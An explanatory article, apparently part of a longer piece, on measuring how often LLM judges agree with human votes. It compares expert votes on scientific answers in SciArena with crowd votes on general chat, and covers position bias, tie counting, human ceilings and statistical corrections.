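# Why AI judges agree less with experts on long scientific answers than with people on general chat

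## How a model judge is checked against people

A model judge is a language model that decides which of two answers to the same question is better. Companies and researchers use model judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and they test a judge by comparing its choices with people's choices on the same answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that on general chat, or everyday requests to an AI assistant, a strong judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Long answers to research questions, with citations to scientific papers, have proved harder to judge. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best judge agreed with researchers' votes on 65.1% of pairs. Whether that is a poor score depends on how one counts the votes and how often researchers agree with each other.

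### From question to verdict

On SciArena, a website where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, a soil scientist might ask whether biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, reduces the nitrous oxide that farmland gives off. The software searches a library of papers and gives the 30 most relevant passages to two models drawn at random. Each model writes an answer with citations. The software then removes bold type, bullet points and similar formatting so that appearance doesn't sway the reader.

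Answer A reads: "Yes. Biochar cuts nitrous oxide emissions from farmland by about half, according to Papers 1 and 2. It also stores carbon and raises crop yields." Answer B reads: "Often, but not everywhere. Paper 1 reports a large fall over eight weeks in laboratory pots, while Paper 3 reports no clear change over two years in a sandy field. The likely cause of the fall is a change in denitrification, the process in which soil microbes turn nitrate into nitrogen gases."

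The scientist reads both answers and votes for B rather than A, a tie, or "both bad". This is an expert vote, a preference from someone trained in the field of the question. A researcher later gives a model judge the same question and answers. Zhao and colleagues prompted the judge to weigh relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, and then to name the better answer. The prompt contains no text from the cited papers except what the answers repeat. If the judge picks A, the pair counts as a disagreement.

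Researchers have proposed several explanations for these disagreements. The judge may lack domain knowledge, such as that an eight-week pot experiment is weak evidence about a field. It has not read the cited papers, so it cannot detect, for example, that Paper 2 measured carbon dioxide and does not support the claim about nitrous oxide. It may also misinterpret specialist terms and be unable to tell whether answer B uses "denitrification" correctly. Or it may understand both answers but reward different qualities than the expert does, preferring a direct reply where the expert values a careful one.

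This procedure, called pairwise comparison, suits long-form answers because they have no single correct wording to check against. A program can grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. For open-ended questions, Zheng and colleagues note that rule-based programs are extremely hard to write and that older metrics, which count words shared with a reference answer, do not work well either. The judge can instead score each answer on its own, but these scores can shift when the judge model changes. It can also use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and score each item separately. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes rubric grading in health settings, where experts write the criteria and models apply them. A drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of systems.

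Developers use the verdicts mainly to rank models on leaderboards and to train them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues), for instance, compares every model with the same reference model and reports each one's win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers its answer. For training, developers collect thousands of pairwise preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, a reward model scores the two answers independently, and the higher score marks the preferred one. Developers can then have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the top score, or adjust the model until its answers earn higher scores. If the preferences came from a judge that favors confident answers such as A, the adjusted model will learn to write more of them.

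### Counting agreement

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people picked. The result depends on how the researcher handles ties and the order of the answers. For each of the ten invented pairs below, the researcher asks the judge twice, once with answer A first and once with answer B first.

| Pair | People's vote | Judge, A shown first | Judge, B shown first | Combined verdict |
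|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | tie |
| 5 | A | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | tie | A | A | A |
| 8 | A | A | B | tie |
| 9 | B | A | A | A |
| 10 | A | A | A | A |

On pairs 4 and 8, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. This is position bias, and it can distort a score badly. Excluding pair 7, where people saw no difference, the judge agrees with people on 7 of 9 pairs (78%) when A always comes first and on 5 of 9 (56%) when B does, even though the answers are the same.

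Zheng and colleagues deal with this by calling the judge in both orders and declaring a winner only when the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, they record a tie. Han and Kim (2026) follow the same rule in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. The evaluation tool *AlpacaEval* makes half as many calls by asking once, in random order, and letting the bias even out over many pairs. Asking twice also shows how often the judge contradicts itself. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) calls this the swap-flip rate, which here is 2 in 10. It separates these reversals from cases in which the judge answers "equal" in both orders. Both appear as ties in the last column, but the judge is consistent only in the second case.

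The agreement rate depends on how the researcher counts ties. If a tie is a third possible outcome, the judge above matches people on 5 of 10 pairs, or 50%, while guessing evenly among the three outcomes would be expected to match 33%. If the researcher drops the three pairs where either the judge or the people called a tie, the judge matches people on 5 of the remaining 7, or 71%, against a chance level of about 50%. If each of those three pairs counts as half a match instead, the judge scores 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. Han and Kim also count a tie as half a point when they calculate how often one system beats another.

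Dropping ties usually raises a judge's measured agreement with people, because the pairs it is least consistent on tend to be the close ones. An agreement figure therefore means little unless readers know how ties were handled. Zhao and colleagues drop the pairs that people called a tie and require the judge to pick one of the two answers. They also sample equal numbers of pairs in which people preferred the first answer and pairs in which they preferred the second, so a judge that always picks the first scores exactly 50%.

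### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore compare a judge with the human ceiling, which is how often two qualified people agree on the same pairs. To measure this ceiling on scientific questions, Zhao and colleagues had a second expert with a closely related research background vote on a sample of pairs that another expert had already judged.

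Suppose a judge agrees with people 65% of the time on two different sets of questions. On the first set, people agree with each other 66% of the time, so the judge is one point behind and replacing a person with it changes almost nothing. On the second set, people agree with each other 82% of the time, so the judge is 17 points behind. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the judge gets 15 of a possible 16 points above chance on the first set and 15 of 32 on the second. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to build a scale for numerical ratings, with random scoring at 0 and agreement among human raters at 1.

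A little algebra brings out what the two cases have in common and what they do not. Assume that every pair has a truly better answer, that each person picks it with probability q, and that people make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement between people = q² + (1 − q)².

If a person picks the better answer with probability q, 66% agreement between two people implies that q is about 0.78, and 82% agreement implies that q is 0.90. A judge that picks the better answer with probability r matches one person's vote with probability qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). Setting this to 65% gives an r of about 0.77 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The first judge is therefore right nearly as often as a person (77% against 78%), while the second is wrong about 31% of the time on questions where a person is wrong 10% of the time. Real pairs differ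 in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but the second judge still falls further short of a person than the first does.

Calling the rate at which people agree with each other a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a judge can exceed it. In the model above, a judge that never erred would match individual votes 78% or 90% of the time, well above the rate at which people match each other. In a smaller example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A matches two of the three voters.

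The same arithmetic can produce an unfair comparison between the judge and people. Many studies pool several people's votes into one majority label and score the judge against it. Pooling removes much of the individual noise, so the label is easier to match than any one person's vote. To give people the same advantage, He and colleagues argue, each person must be scored against the pooled label of the others. *AlpacaEval* does this with four people per pair, comparing each with the majority of the other three, and treats the judge the same way.

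Who the people are also matters, because experts and paid crowd workers may want different things from the same text. Narayanan (2026) argues in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that readers can conclude little from an agreement figure unless the panel is identified.

### Kappa, Spearman correlation and Elo scores

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. If two graders both choose A nine times out of ten, they will agree often without either of them reading anything. Kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance from how often each grader uses each option, and divides by the most that could have remained:

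kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the seven pairs without ties in the table, observed agreement is 71%, chance agreement is 51%, and kappa is 0.42. With two evenly balanced outcomes, 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.30 and 82% to 0.64. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gives the usual labels: "fair" from 0.2 to 0.4, "moderate" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "substantial" above 0.6.

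Spearman rank correlation compares two orderings, such as a leaderboard built from people's votes and one built from a judge's verdicts. It is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one reverses the other. If a judge's ranking of five systems differs from people's only in swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9. Some studies instead use Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of systems are in the same order on both lists and would be 0.8 here.

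An Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, turns wins and losses into a single number per system. The gap between two scores predicts how often one system will beat the other:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 about 76%. In the original method, each result changes both ratings, so the final ratings depend on the order of the contests. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the strengths together from the full set of votes and treats a tie as half a win for each side. Researchers can also add terms to the model for features of the answers, such as length or number of citations. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of that feature win more often than the strength of the two systems alone would predict.

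### Single pairs and whole leaderboards

High agreement on pairs does not guarantee a high correlation between leaderboards, or the reverse. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 60 of 100 questions. A judge that agrees with them only 65% of the time, and is equally likely to err whichever system they preferred, will turn 21 of X's wins into losses and 14 of its losses into wins, leaving X with 53 wins. The judge was wrong on 35 questions and still ranked X first, although it would take many more than 100 questions to distinguish so small a lead from chance.

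Now suppose people prefer X to Y on 54 of the 100 questions, and a second judge agrees with them on 90, but all ten of its errors favour Y. The judge gives X only 44 wins and wrongly ranks Y first. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ranking depends on how the errors are distributed across the systems as well as how many there are. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) likewise recommends testing a judge directly on how it ranks systems if it will be used for that.

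A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard averages over hundreds of verdicts, so scattered mistakes largely cancel. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the judge's 35 wrong verdicts go into its training data along with the 65 right ones.

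## Recorded votes: general chat against scientific questions

The judge in those examples was right on 65 pairs in 100, close to the 65.1% that the best judge scored on scientific questions. The best-known figure for general chat, from 2023, is about 15 points higher. In more recent tests on chat votes, though, the best judges scored between 65% and 82%, depending on the votes and the method.

### Chat figures from 2023

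The best-known figure comes from Zheng and colleagues. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, they found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, about as often as people agreed with each other.

*AlpacaEval* also covers everyday requests but reports lower agreement. For each of about 650 instructions, four paid crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, picked the better of two answers. The GPT-4 judge matched their majority vote 69.2% of the time, while a single crowdworker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. The judge cost $13.60 per thousand verdicts, compared with $300 for people.

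The judge beat the average crowdworker mainly because it was more consistent. When the developers had it judge the same pair several times, a single verdict differed from its usual one about 15% of the time. A single crowdworker differed from the majority of the other three 34% of the time. Even after averaging out this noise, the judge's usual verdict differed from the crowd's on 28% of the instructions. The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-4's score, which was between 65.3% and 66.9% with three other prompts.

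Always choosing the longer answer, without reading either one, matched the crowd 62.2% of the time, only seven points less than the judge. When one answer was clearly longer, crowdworkers chose it 64% of the time and the judge chose it 68% of the time. The developers suspect that this preference is partly a bias in the crowdworkers, and warn that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy. A judge can therefore score well on these votes without being good at spotting errors.

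### More recent tests on chat votes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 newer judges on 17 public data sets. The judges are all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Several of the data sets record people's votes on pairs of answers. The table gives the share of these votes that the judges matched, excluding pairs that people called a tie.

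| Source of the votes | Pairs tested | Average of 21 judges | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, the 2023 votes from Zheng and colleagues | 783 | 62.1% | 73.6% (Gemma-3-27B) |
| PPE, a test set for reward models | 1,000 | 63.8% | 69.7% (Kimi-K3) |
| Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots | 1,000 | 60.4% | 65.4% (Gemma-4-31B) |
| WebGPT, answers that a model wrote using a web browser | 756 | 64.7% | 70.4% (Qwen3.5-27B) |

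These scores probably understate how well the judges can do. Cao and colleagues let judges call a tie, and a tie cannot match a vote for one of the two answers. Some of the results are hard to explain unless ties or unreadable replies counted as misses. For example, Qwen3.5-4B matched people's votes on summaries only 33.7% of the time, while random guessing would match about 50%. On the MT-Bench votes, a model with 397 billion parameters scored 51.3%, while a model from the same family with 2 billion parameters scored 65.0%.

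A second procedure in the same study always produces a winner. The researchers asked each judge to compare the two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, then used other votes from the same data set to learn a weight for each quality. This raised the best score on the MT-Bench votes to 81.4%, in line with the 2023 figure. On the Arena votes, the best score rose only to 67.2%, even with weights learned from 3,000 other Arena votes.

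Some Arena votes are hard for anyone to predict. One user asked whether 1 + 1 is 11. One answer treated the question as a joke but noted that the sum is 2. The other corrected the user and explained how adding numbers differs from placing digits side by side. The recorded vote favoured the correction. When Cao and colleagues showed the same pair to seven people, four preferred the joke, one preferred the correction and two chose neither. The 21 judges split 11 to 10 in favour of the correction. The researchers selected this case because the judges disagreed on it, so it is not typical, but it shows that a vote can depend on taste when both answers get the fact right.

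*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on chat. In its method, a judge lists the differences between two answers, writes a rubric for that pair, and compares the answers on each item. Six open-weight models using this method matched between 73.5% and 82.3% of votes on the Chinese-language part of PPE (about 1,200 of its 16,000 pairs).

The 82.3% is not directly comparable with the 69.7% in the table, and the difference in language is only one reason. Jia and colleagues marked votes they considered obvious errors, after checking them with several strong judges and human reviewers. Setting those votes aside would raise agreement almost automatically, because strong judges helped identify them. The team also adjusted its general rubric using a small set of preferences from the same kind of data. Without that adjustment, the best model scored 80.9%.

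### How researchers voted on SciArena

Chat websites collect votes from anyone who visits. For the first phase of SciArena, Zhao and colleagues instead recruited 102 researchers in engineering, healthcare, natural science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI tools for searching the literature. Many were doctoral students. All took a one-hour training session before voting.

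The researchers asked the kinds of questions that come up in their own work. About a third asked for an explanation of a concept, such as how a type of lens surface affects the design of optical systems. Another quarter asked about the state of the art in a field, and 23% asked about open problems, such as the difficulty of characterising large RNA molecules for use in medicine. Fewer than 5% asked for a list of papers. A long answer to most of these questions can be good in several ways, and a reader needs some knowledge of the field to tell which answer is better.

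For each question, the software searches more than 100 million abstracts and the full text of 11.7 million papers. It collects up to 40 passages and 20 abstracts, and a ranking model keeps the best 30. Both answering models receive the same 30 texts and may cite only those papers, so neither answer can win because its model ran a better search. The answers can still differ in which papers they use, how accurately they describe them and how well they explain the result.

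The models are instructed to write in plain text, but some add formatting anyway, so another language model, first GPT-4o and later GPT-4.1, strips it out. It also puts all citations in the same style and moves them to the ends of sentences or clauses. The researcher then compares two plain texts without knowing which models wrote them.

By January 11, 2026, Zhao and colleagues had collected 20,832 votes on answers from 47 models:

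| Vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 9,107 | 43.7% |
| Second answer better | 9,392 | 45.1% |
| Tie | 1,746 | 8.4% |
| Both bad | 587 | 2.8% |

The researchers picked a winner in almost nine cases out of ten. They chose the first and second answers almost equally often, which suggests that they had no strong habit of choosing by position.

Vote totals for SciArena vary with the date and with who is included. In July 2025, Ai2, the research institute that hosted the website, reported more than 13,000 votes from the 102 researchers. The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives more than 19,000. Ai2 closed the website on July 15, 2026, and its closing note lists only 3,919 votes, from 1,693 users. The note gives no reason for the smaller total, which may cover only members of the public who used the site and leave out the recruited researchers.

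### Testing judges on the researchers' votes

Zhao and colleagues built SciArena-Eval from these votes to test model judges. They drew 2,000 pairs at random, 500 from each of the four disciplines. Every pair has a winner, and in each discipline the first answer won exactly half the pairs.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the judge's short prompt from the one in *AlpacaEval*. It first tells the model that it is an expert in scientific literature synthesis and lists its four criteria, from relevance to the use of citations. The researcher's question follows, then the two answers, labelled "Output (a)" and "Output (b)". The last line reads, "Which is best, Output (a) or Output (b)?" The prompt includes no example of a good verdict.

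The judge receives no text from the cited papers, so it cannot check a citation against its source. This may lower its agreement with researchers who know the papers.

Zhao and colleagues tested 13 models with this prompt, one of them at two settings. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering. Hybrid models can do this or answer directly.

| Judge | Type | Agreement with researchers |
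|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high effort | reasoning | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | non-reasoning | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | reasoning | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | non-reasoning | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | non-reasoning | 60.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro-Preview | hybrid | 60.3% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | hybrid | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | hybrid | 58.1% |
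| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Preview | hybrid | 57.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | non-reasoning | 57.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | non-reasoning | 57.5% |
| Guessing | | 50.0% |

All the judges did better than guessing, but only 7.6 points separate the best from the worst. With 2,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of neighbouring models in the table means little. For example, the 0.3-point gap between o3 and o4-mini comes to six pairs.

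### Does reasoning make a better judge?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally judge better than non-reasoning models from the same company. They point out that o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 by 2.9 points, or 58 pairs, and that DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.7 points, or 14 pairs. The DeepSeek difference is too small to count as evidence by itself. The OpenAI difference is more convincing, but those two models differ in ways besides reasoning.

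GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Raising the effort from medium to high improved its score by 2.6 points, but at medium effort it scored 1.3 points below GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers. Even at high effort it did no better than o4-mini, an older model. More reasoning may help a judge somewhat, but no model in the table comes close to the rate at which researchers agree with each other.

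Skill at writing scientific answers also doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. GPT-5 ranks third on the SciArena leaderboard, which is based on how often researchers prefer a model's answers, while o4-mini ranks thirteenth. As a judge, o4-mini matches or beats GPT-5, depending on GPT-5's effort setting.

The model o3 leads both lists, which may be partly because judges tend to favour their own writing, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes. If researchers also like o3's answers, o3 would gain agreement by choosing them. A rough calculation shows that this effect must be small. In the full set of votes, o3 wrote one of the answers in about 5% of pairs, and its Elo score implies that it beats an average model about 70% of the time. If it always chose its own answers, it would match researchers on 70% of those pairs instead of 65%, which would add only a quarter of a percentage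 point to its overall agreement. That is about the size of its lead over o4-mini, but far less than its lead over GPT-4.1.

The newest judge in the published table is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, later joined the leaderboard as writers, but the table has no scores for them as judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examines four model judges alongside 12,249 SciArena votes, but its subject is how features of the answers, such as citations, influence preferences.

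### Comparing the two sets of scores

Zhao and colleagues contrast o3's 65.1% with results above 70% for similar judges on two general-purpose benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildChat. This comparison needs some care because their paper calls the 70% a correlation, while the Ai2 announcement calls it accuracy, a different measure. In the main results table of *AlpacaEval*, no judge agrees with people more than 69.2% of the time, although several have a correlation of 0.9 or higher when ranking whole systems.

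The size of the gap depends heavily on which chat votes are used for comparison. The science score is about 15 points below the 2023 MT-Bench figure and four points below the AlpacaEval figure. It is only 0.3 points below the best judge's score on the Arena votes, well within the margin of error. These comparisons also involve different judges and counting rules, so none of them isolates the effect of subject matter.

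Voters agree with each other more often on scientific questions than on general chat. A single crowdworker matched the majority of the others on 65.7% of AlpacaEval pairs, whereas two researchers with similar backgrounds agreed on 82% of SciArena pairs. An AI judge that matches human votes 65% of the time is therefore about as good as a person on AlpacaEval but well short of one on SciArena.

### Newer judges on long reports

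*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) gives some idea of how newer judges handle long, technical answers, though not answers about scientific papers. The researchers built a website where people upload their own data and ask for an analysis. Two AI agents do the analysis separately, and the user picks the better result without knowing which model produced it. The reports average 13 pages and about 3,200 words, and include charts and tables.

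The researchers gave 500 of these pairs to three model judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the users' votes 67.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so these scores are statistically indistinguishable from o3's 65.1% on SciArena-Eval. Agreement of about two-thirds is therefore not confined to older models, but newer judges might score differently on scientific questions, because both the task and the voters are different.

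The judges and the users also seemed to choose reports for different reasons. When one report had more figures than the other, users chose it 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7% on average. The judges more often chose the report whose agent had made more tool calls (steps of code or other operations). Their explanations emphasized checks on the results, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

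Sun and colleagues looked at 37 pairs in which the judges rated one report's figures as better and the other report as more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in only 41%. The sample is small, and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. Users may have cared more about clear charts, or they may have disagreed with the judges about which analysis was right.

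It is also unclear how much better a judge could do on these reports. Each pair has only one human vote, so there is no measure of how often two users would agree. The judges are already close to the human level if users agree about as often as AlpacaEval's crowdworkers, but far below it if users agree as often as SciArena's researchers.

The disagreements changed the ranking of the 12 models that wrote the reports. Sun and colleagues ranked the models from the users' votes, then from each judge's verdicts on the same 500 pairs. The Spearman correlation with the users' ranking was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although the three judges had matched individual votes at almost the same rate as each other.

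## How much of the difference comes from the measurement

Zhao and colleagues call the figure of more than 70% for chat judges a correlation, while Ai2's announcement calls it accuracy. The figure is hard to trace, and neither of the cited sources, AlpacaEval and WildChat, supports it as a rate of agreement on individual pairs of responses.

### Where the 70% comes from

*AlpacaEval* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between its GPT-4 judge and people. The developers warn that this figure is unreliable because it compares two leaderboards of only nine models. They also recommend choosing a judge with a correlation above roughly 0.7. The "70% correlation" that Zhao and colleagues cite may come from this recommendation, which is a minimum rather than a measured result.

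*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, reports no figure of either kind. The team collected about a million conversations by offering the public free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-4 grade a chatbot trained on those conversations but did not check GPT-4's grades against human votes.

The SciArena team may have been thinking of *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a related benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from the same logs. For each request, a GPT-4-Turbo judge works through a checklist and compares a model's answer with those of three baseline models. Across the top six models, the scores correlate at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. This is good evidence that the judge can rank chatbots, but each model's score averages about 3,000 verdicts, so the correlation does not measure how often a single verdict is right.

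That leaves AlpacaEval's 69.2% agreement on single pairs against SciArena-Eval's 65.1%, a gap of four points.

### Matching one vote or a majority of three

Even these two scores measure different things. AlpacaEval compares its judge's choices with the majority vote of three crowdworkers, which is easier to match than the single researcher's vote used in SciArena-Eval.

Neither team published a correction for this, so the figures below are new estimates from their scores. They use the same simple model as before, in which people are equally accurate and make errors independently. In that model, 82% agreement means that an expert is right 90% of the time, and a judge that scores 65.1% is right about 69% of the time.

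AlpacaEval needs one more step. If a crowdworker is right with probability q, the majority of three is right with probability

M = 3q² − 2q³.

One crowdworker matches that majority 65.7% of the time, so qM + (1 − q)(1 − M) = 0.657. Solving this puts one crowdworker's accuracy (q) at about 74% and the majority's (M) at about 83%. The judge matches the majority 69.2% of the time, so it is right about 79% of the time.

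| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | SciArena-Eval, o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Published agreement | 69.2% (majority of three) | 65.1% (one vote) |
| Agreement with a single vote | about 64% | 65.1% |
| Two people agree with each other | about 61% | 82% |
| A person picks the better answer | about 74% | 90% |
| The judge picks the better answer | about 79% | about 69% |

When both comparisons use one vote per pair, the four-point gap disappears. GPT-4 would match about 64% of crowdworkers' votes, while o3 matches about 65% of researchers' votes. But researchers agree with each other more often than crowdworkers do, and adjusting for that difference produces a gap of about ten points.

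Sampling error makes both gaps uncertain. The margin of error is about two points either way for o3's score, based on 2,000 pairs, and about three for the GPT-4 judge's, based on 650 instructions. The published gap of four points is therefore barely larger than chance could produce. The corrected gap of ten points has a margin of roughly six, because the correction magnifies errors in the original scores. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the same 102 people cast many of the SciArena votes, so each person's habits affect many pairs.

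The judges also differ. GPT-4, released in 2023, judged the general chat answers, while o3, a generally stronger model released in 2025, judged the science benchmark.

### How reliable are the researchers' votes?

The ten-point gap depends on the 82%, which Zhao and colleagues measured on 400 pairs, 100 from each discipline. Agreement was highest in healthcare, at 87%, and lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%. With 100 pairs each, even that difference could be chance. When the researchers voted again on pairs they had judged at least two weeks earlier, they repeated their earlier vote 94% of the time.

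Three of the paper's authors reviewed a random sample of 150 public votes and set aside 17 because they did not know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but debatable, and 9.0% wrong. The 9.0% is not directly comparable with the 18% of pairs on which two researchers disagreed, because assessing a vote already cast is a more lenient test than voting independently and comparing the results.

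Zhao and colleagues report 82% agreement between experts and a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, but with two equally common outcomes, 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. They used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, such as one expert voting for answer A and the other for a tie. This suggests that the 400 pairs included ties. SciArena-Eval leaves out every pair that the original voter called a tie, so its human ceiling may not be 82%.

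The ceiling could be higher if a tie counts as halfway between the two answers and ties are as common as in the full set of votes. The two published figures are then consistent if experts picked opposite winners on about 6% of pairs and only one of them called a tie on about 12%. When both experts picked a winner, they would have agreed about 93% of the time. With that ceiling, o3's estimated accuracy falls from 69% to 66%.

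It could also be lower, because agreement between experts depends heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank long reports on computer-science questions. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie against a win counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule, which the paper describes as half credit. But half credit for every disagreement would raise the figure only to 77.5%, so the rule must have been more generous or one of the numbers is wrong.

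For o3 to be as accurate as the GPT-4 judge in the calculation above, SciArena's experts would have to agree on only about 63% of pairs. Scientists sometimes agree that rarely. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), independent reviewers rating novelty, feasibility and probability agreed 61.0% of the time. Reward models trained on such ratings reached 62% to 69%, so a judge in that range can do better than a second reviewer. But nothing in the SciArena results suggests that its experts agree that rarely.

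### Where the correction could fail

The correction treats disagreement between people as random error, but the repeat votes suggest otherwise. If the disagreement were mostly random error, researchers would contradict themselves about as often as each other. Instead, they changed their own vote 6% of the time and differed from a colleague 18% of the time. Some may have remembered their first vote, but much of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences in what they value. In those cases neither researcher is wrong, and "right 90% of the time" means choosing what most similar experts would choose 90% of the time.

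The correction also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, experts would always agree on 64% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 36%, which would still give 82% agreement. o3's 65.1% would then mean that it was right on about 74% of the clear pairs, where the experts are never wrong, so it would still fall short of them. This extreme cannot describe AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 matched the majority more often than a single crowdworker did, because no judge could do that if the crowdworkers were tossing a coin on every unclear pair.

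Shared biases are a more serious problem. After the same correction, always choosing the longer answer on AlpacaEval picks the "better" one about 68% of the time, almost as often as o3 does on science. If crowdworkers and GPT-4 both favour length, some of GPT-4's 79% reflects that shared bias rather than good judgement.

Narayanan shows that two groups of people can rate the same texts very differently. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for qualities such as coherence and relevance. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the others' average. A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation either, because the experts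 predicted the crowd's ratings just as poorly, and a judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed much more with the experts but hardly more with the crowd.

The cause of this split is unclear. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, on their own. Both groups were consistent, so correcting for noise would not have revealed the problem. AlpacaEval's 79% and SciArena's 69% may measure agreement with two different ideas of a good answer, so the difference between them does not show how much harder science is to judge.

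Collecting several votes on each SciArena pair would solve part of this, because researchers could then estimate each voter's accuracy and each pair's difficulty instead of assuming that all voters are equally accurate and all pairs equally difficult. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recounts that Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each rater's reliability from how raters disagree with one another, and that later methods also estimate each item's difficulty. Researchers would still need an outside standard to detect a bias that all the voters share.

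### Close pairs

Some pairs of models in SciArena are nearly evenly matched. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the models with the most votes, are 15 Elo points apart, which implies that researchers would prefer GPT-4.1 only 52% of the time. By contrast, o3 is 322 points above Llama-4-Scout, which implies a win rate of 86%.

Across the whole collection, the published ratings and vote counts suggest that the models behind two randomly drawn answers differ by about 80 rating points on average. A rule that always chose the answer from the higher-rated model, without reading either answer, would then match roughly 62% of votes. Several of the judges scored no better after reading both answers, though they did not know which models had written them.

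Close pairs should make people disagree too, yet SciArena's researchers agreed 82% of the time. So closeness can explain the judges' shortfall only if it affects judges more than people. Hwang and colleagues found signs of this. They tested ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each report on several measures, and counted the report with the higher average as the winner. They compared these winners with the experts' choices for different groups of report-writing systems.

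| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Benchmark agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Top three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Because these rates count a tie as a third outcome, 43.4% is not worse than chance, though it would be with only two outcomes. The benchmark's agreement with the experts was 12 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other when comparing the top two systems, but 11 points higher when comparing the best and the worst.

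This result is tentative. The study had 600 comparisons spread over 15 possible pairings, so each two-system row probably covers only about 40. The experts and the benchmark also ranked the same systems first and last overall, which almost guarantees high agreement in the bottom row. Still, some of o3's shortfall on SciArena may come from closely matched systems rather than from the subject. Researchers could check by splitting SciArena-Eval by Elo gap and comparing the judges with a second expert in each group.

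### Does o3 favour its own answers?

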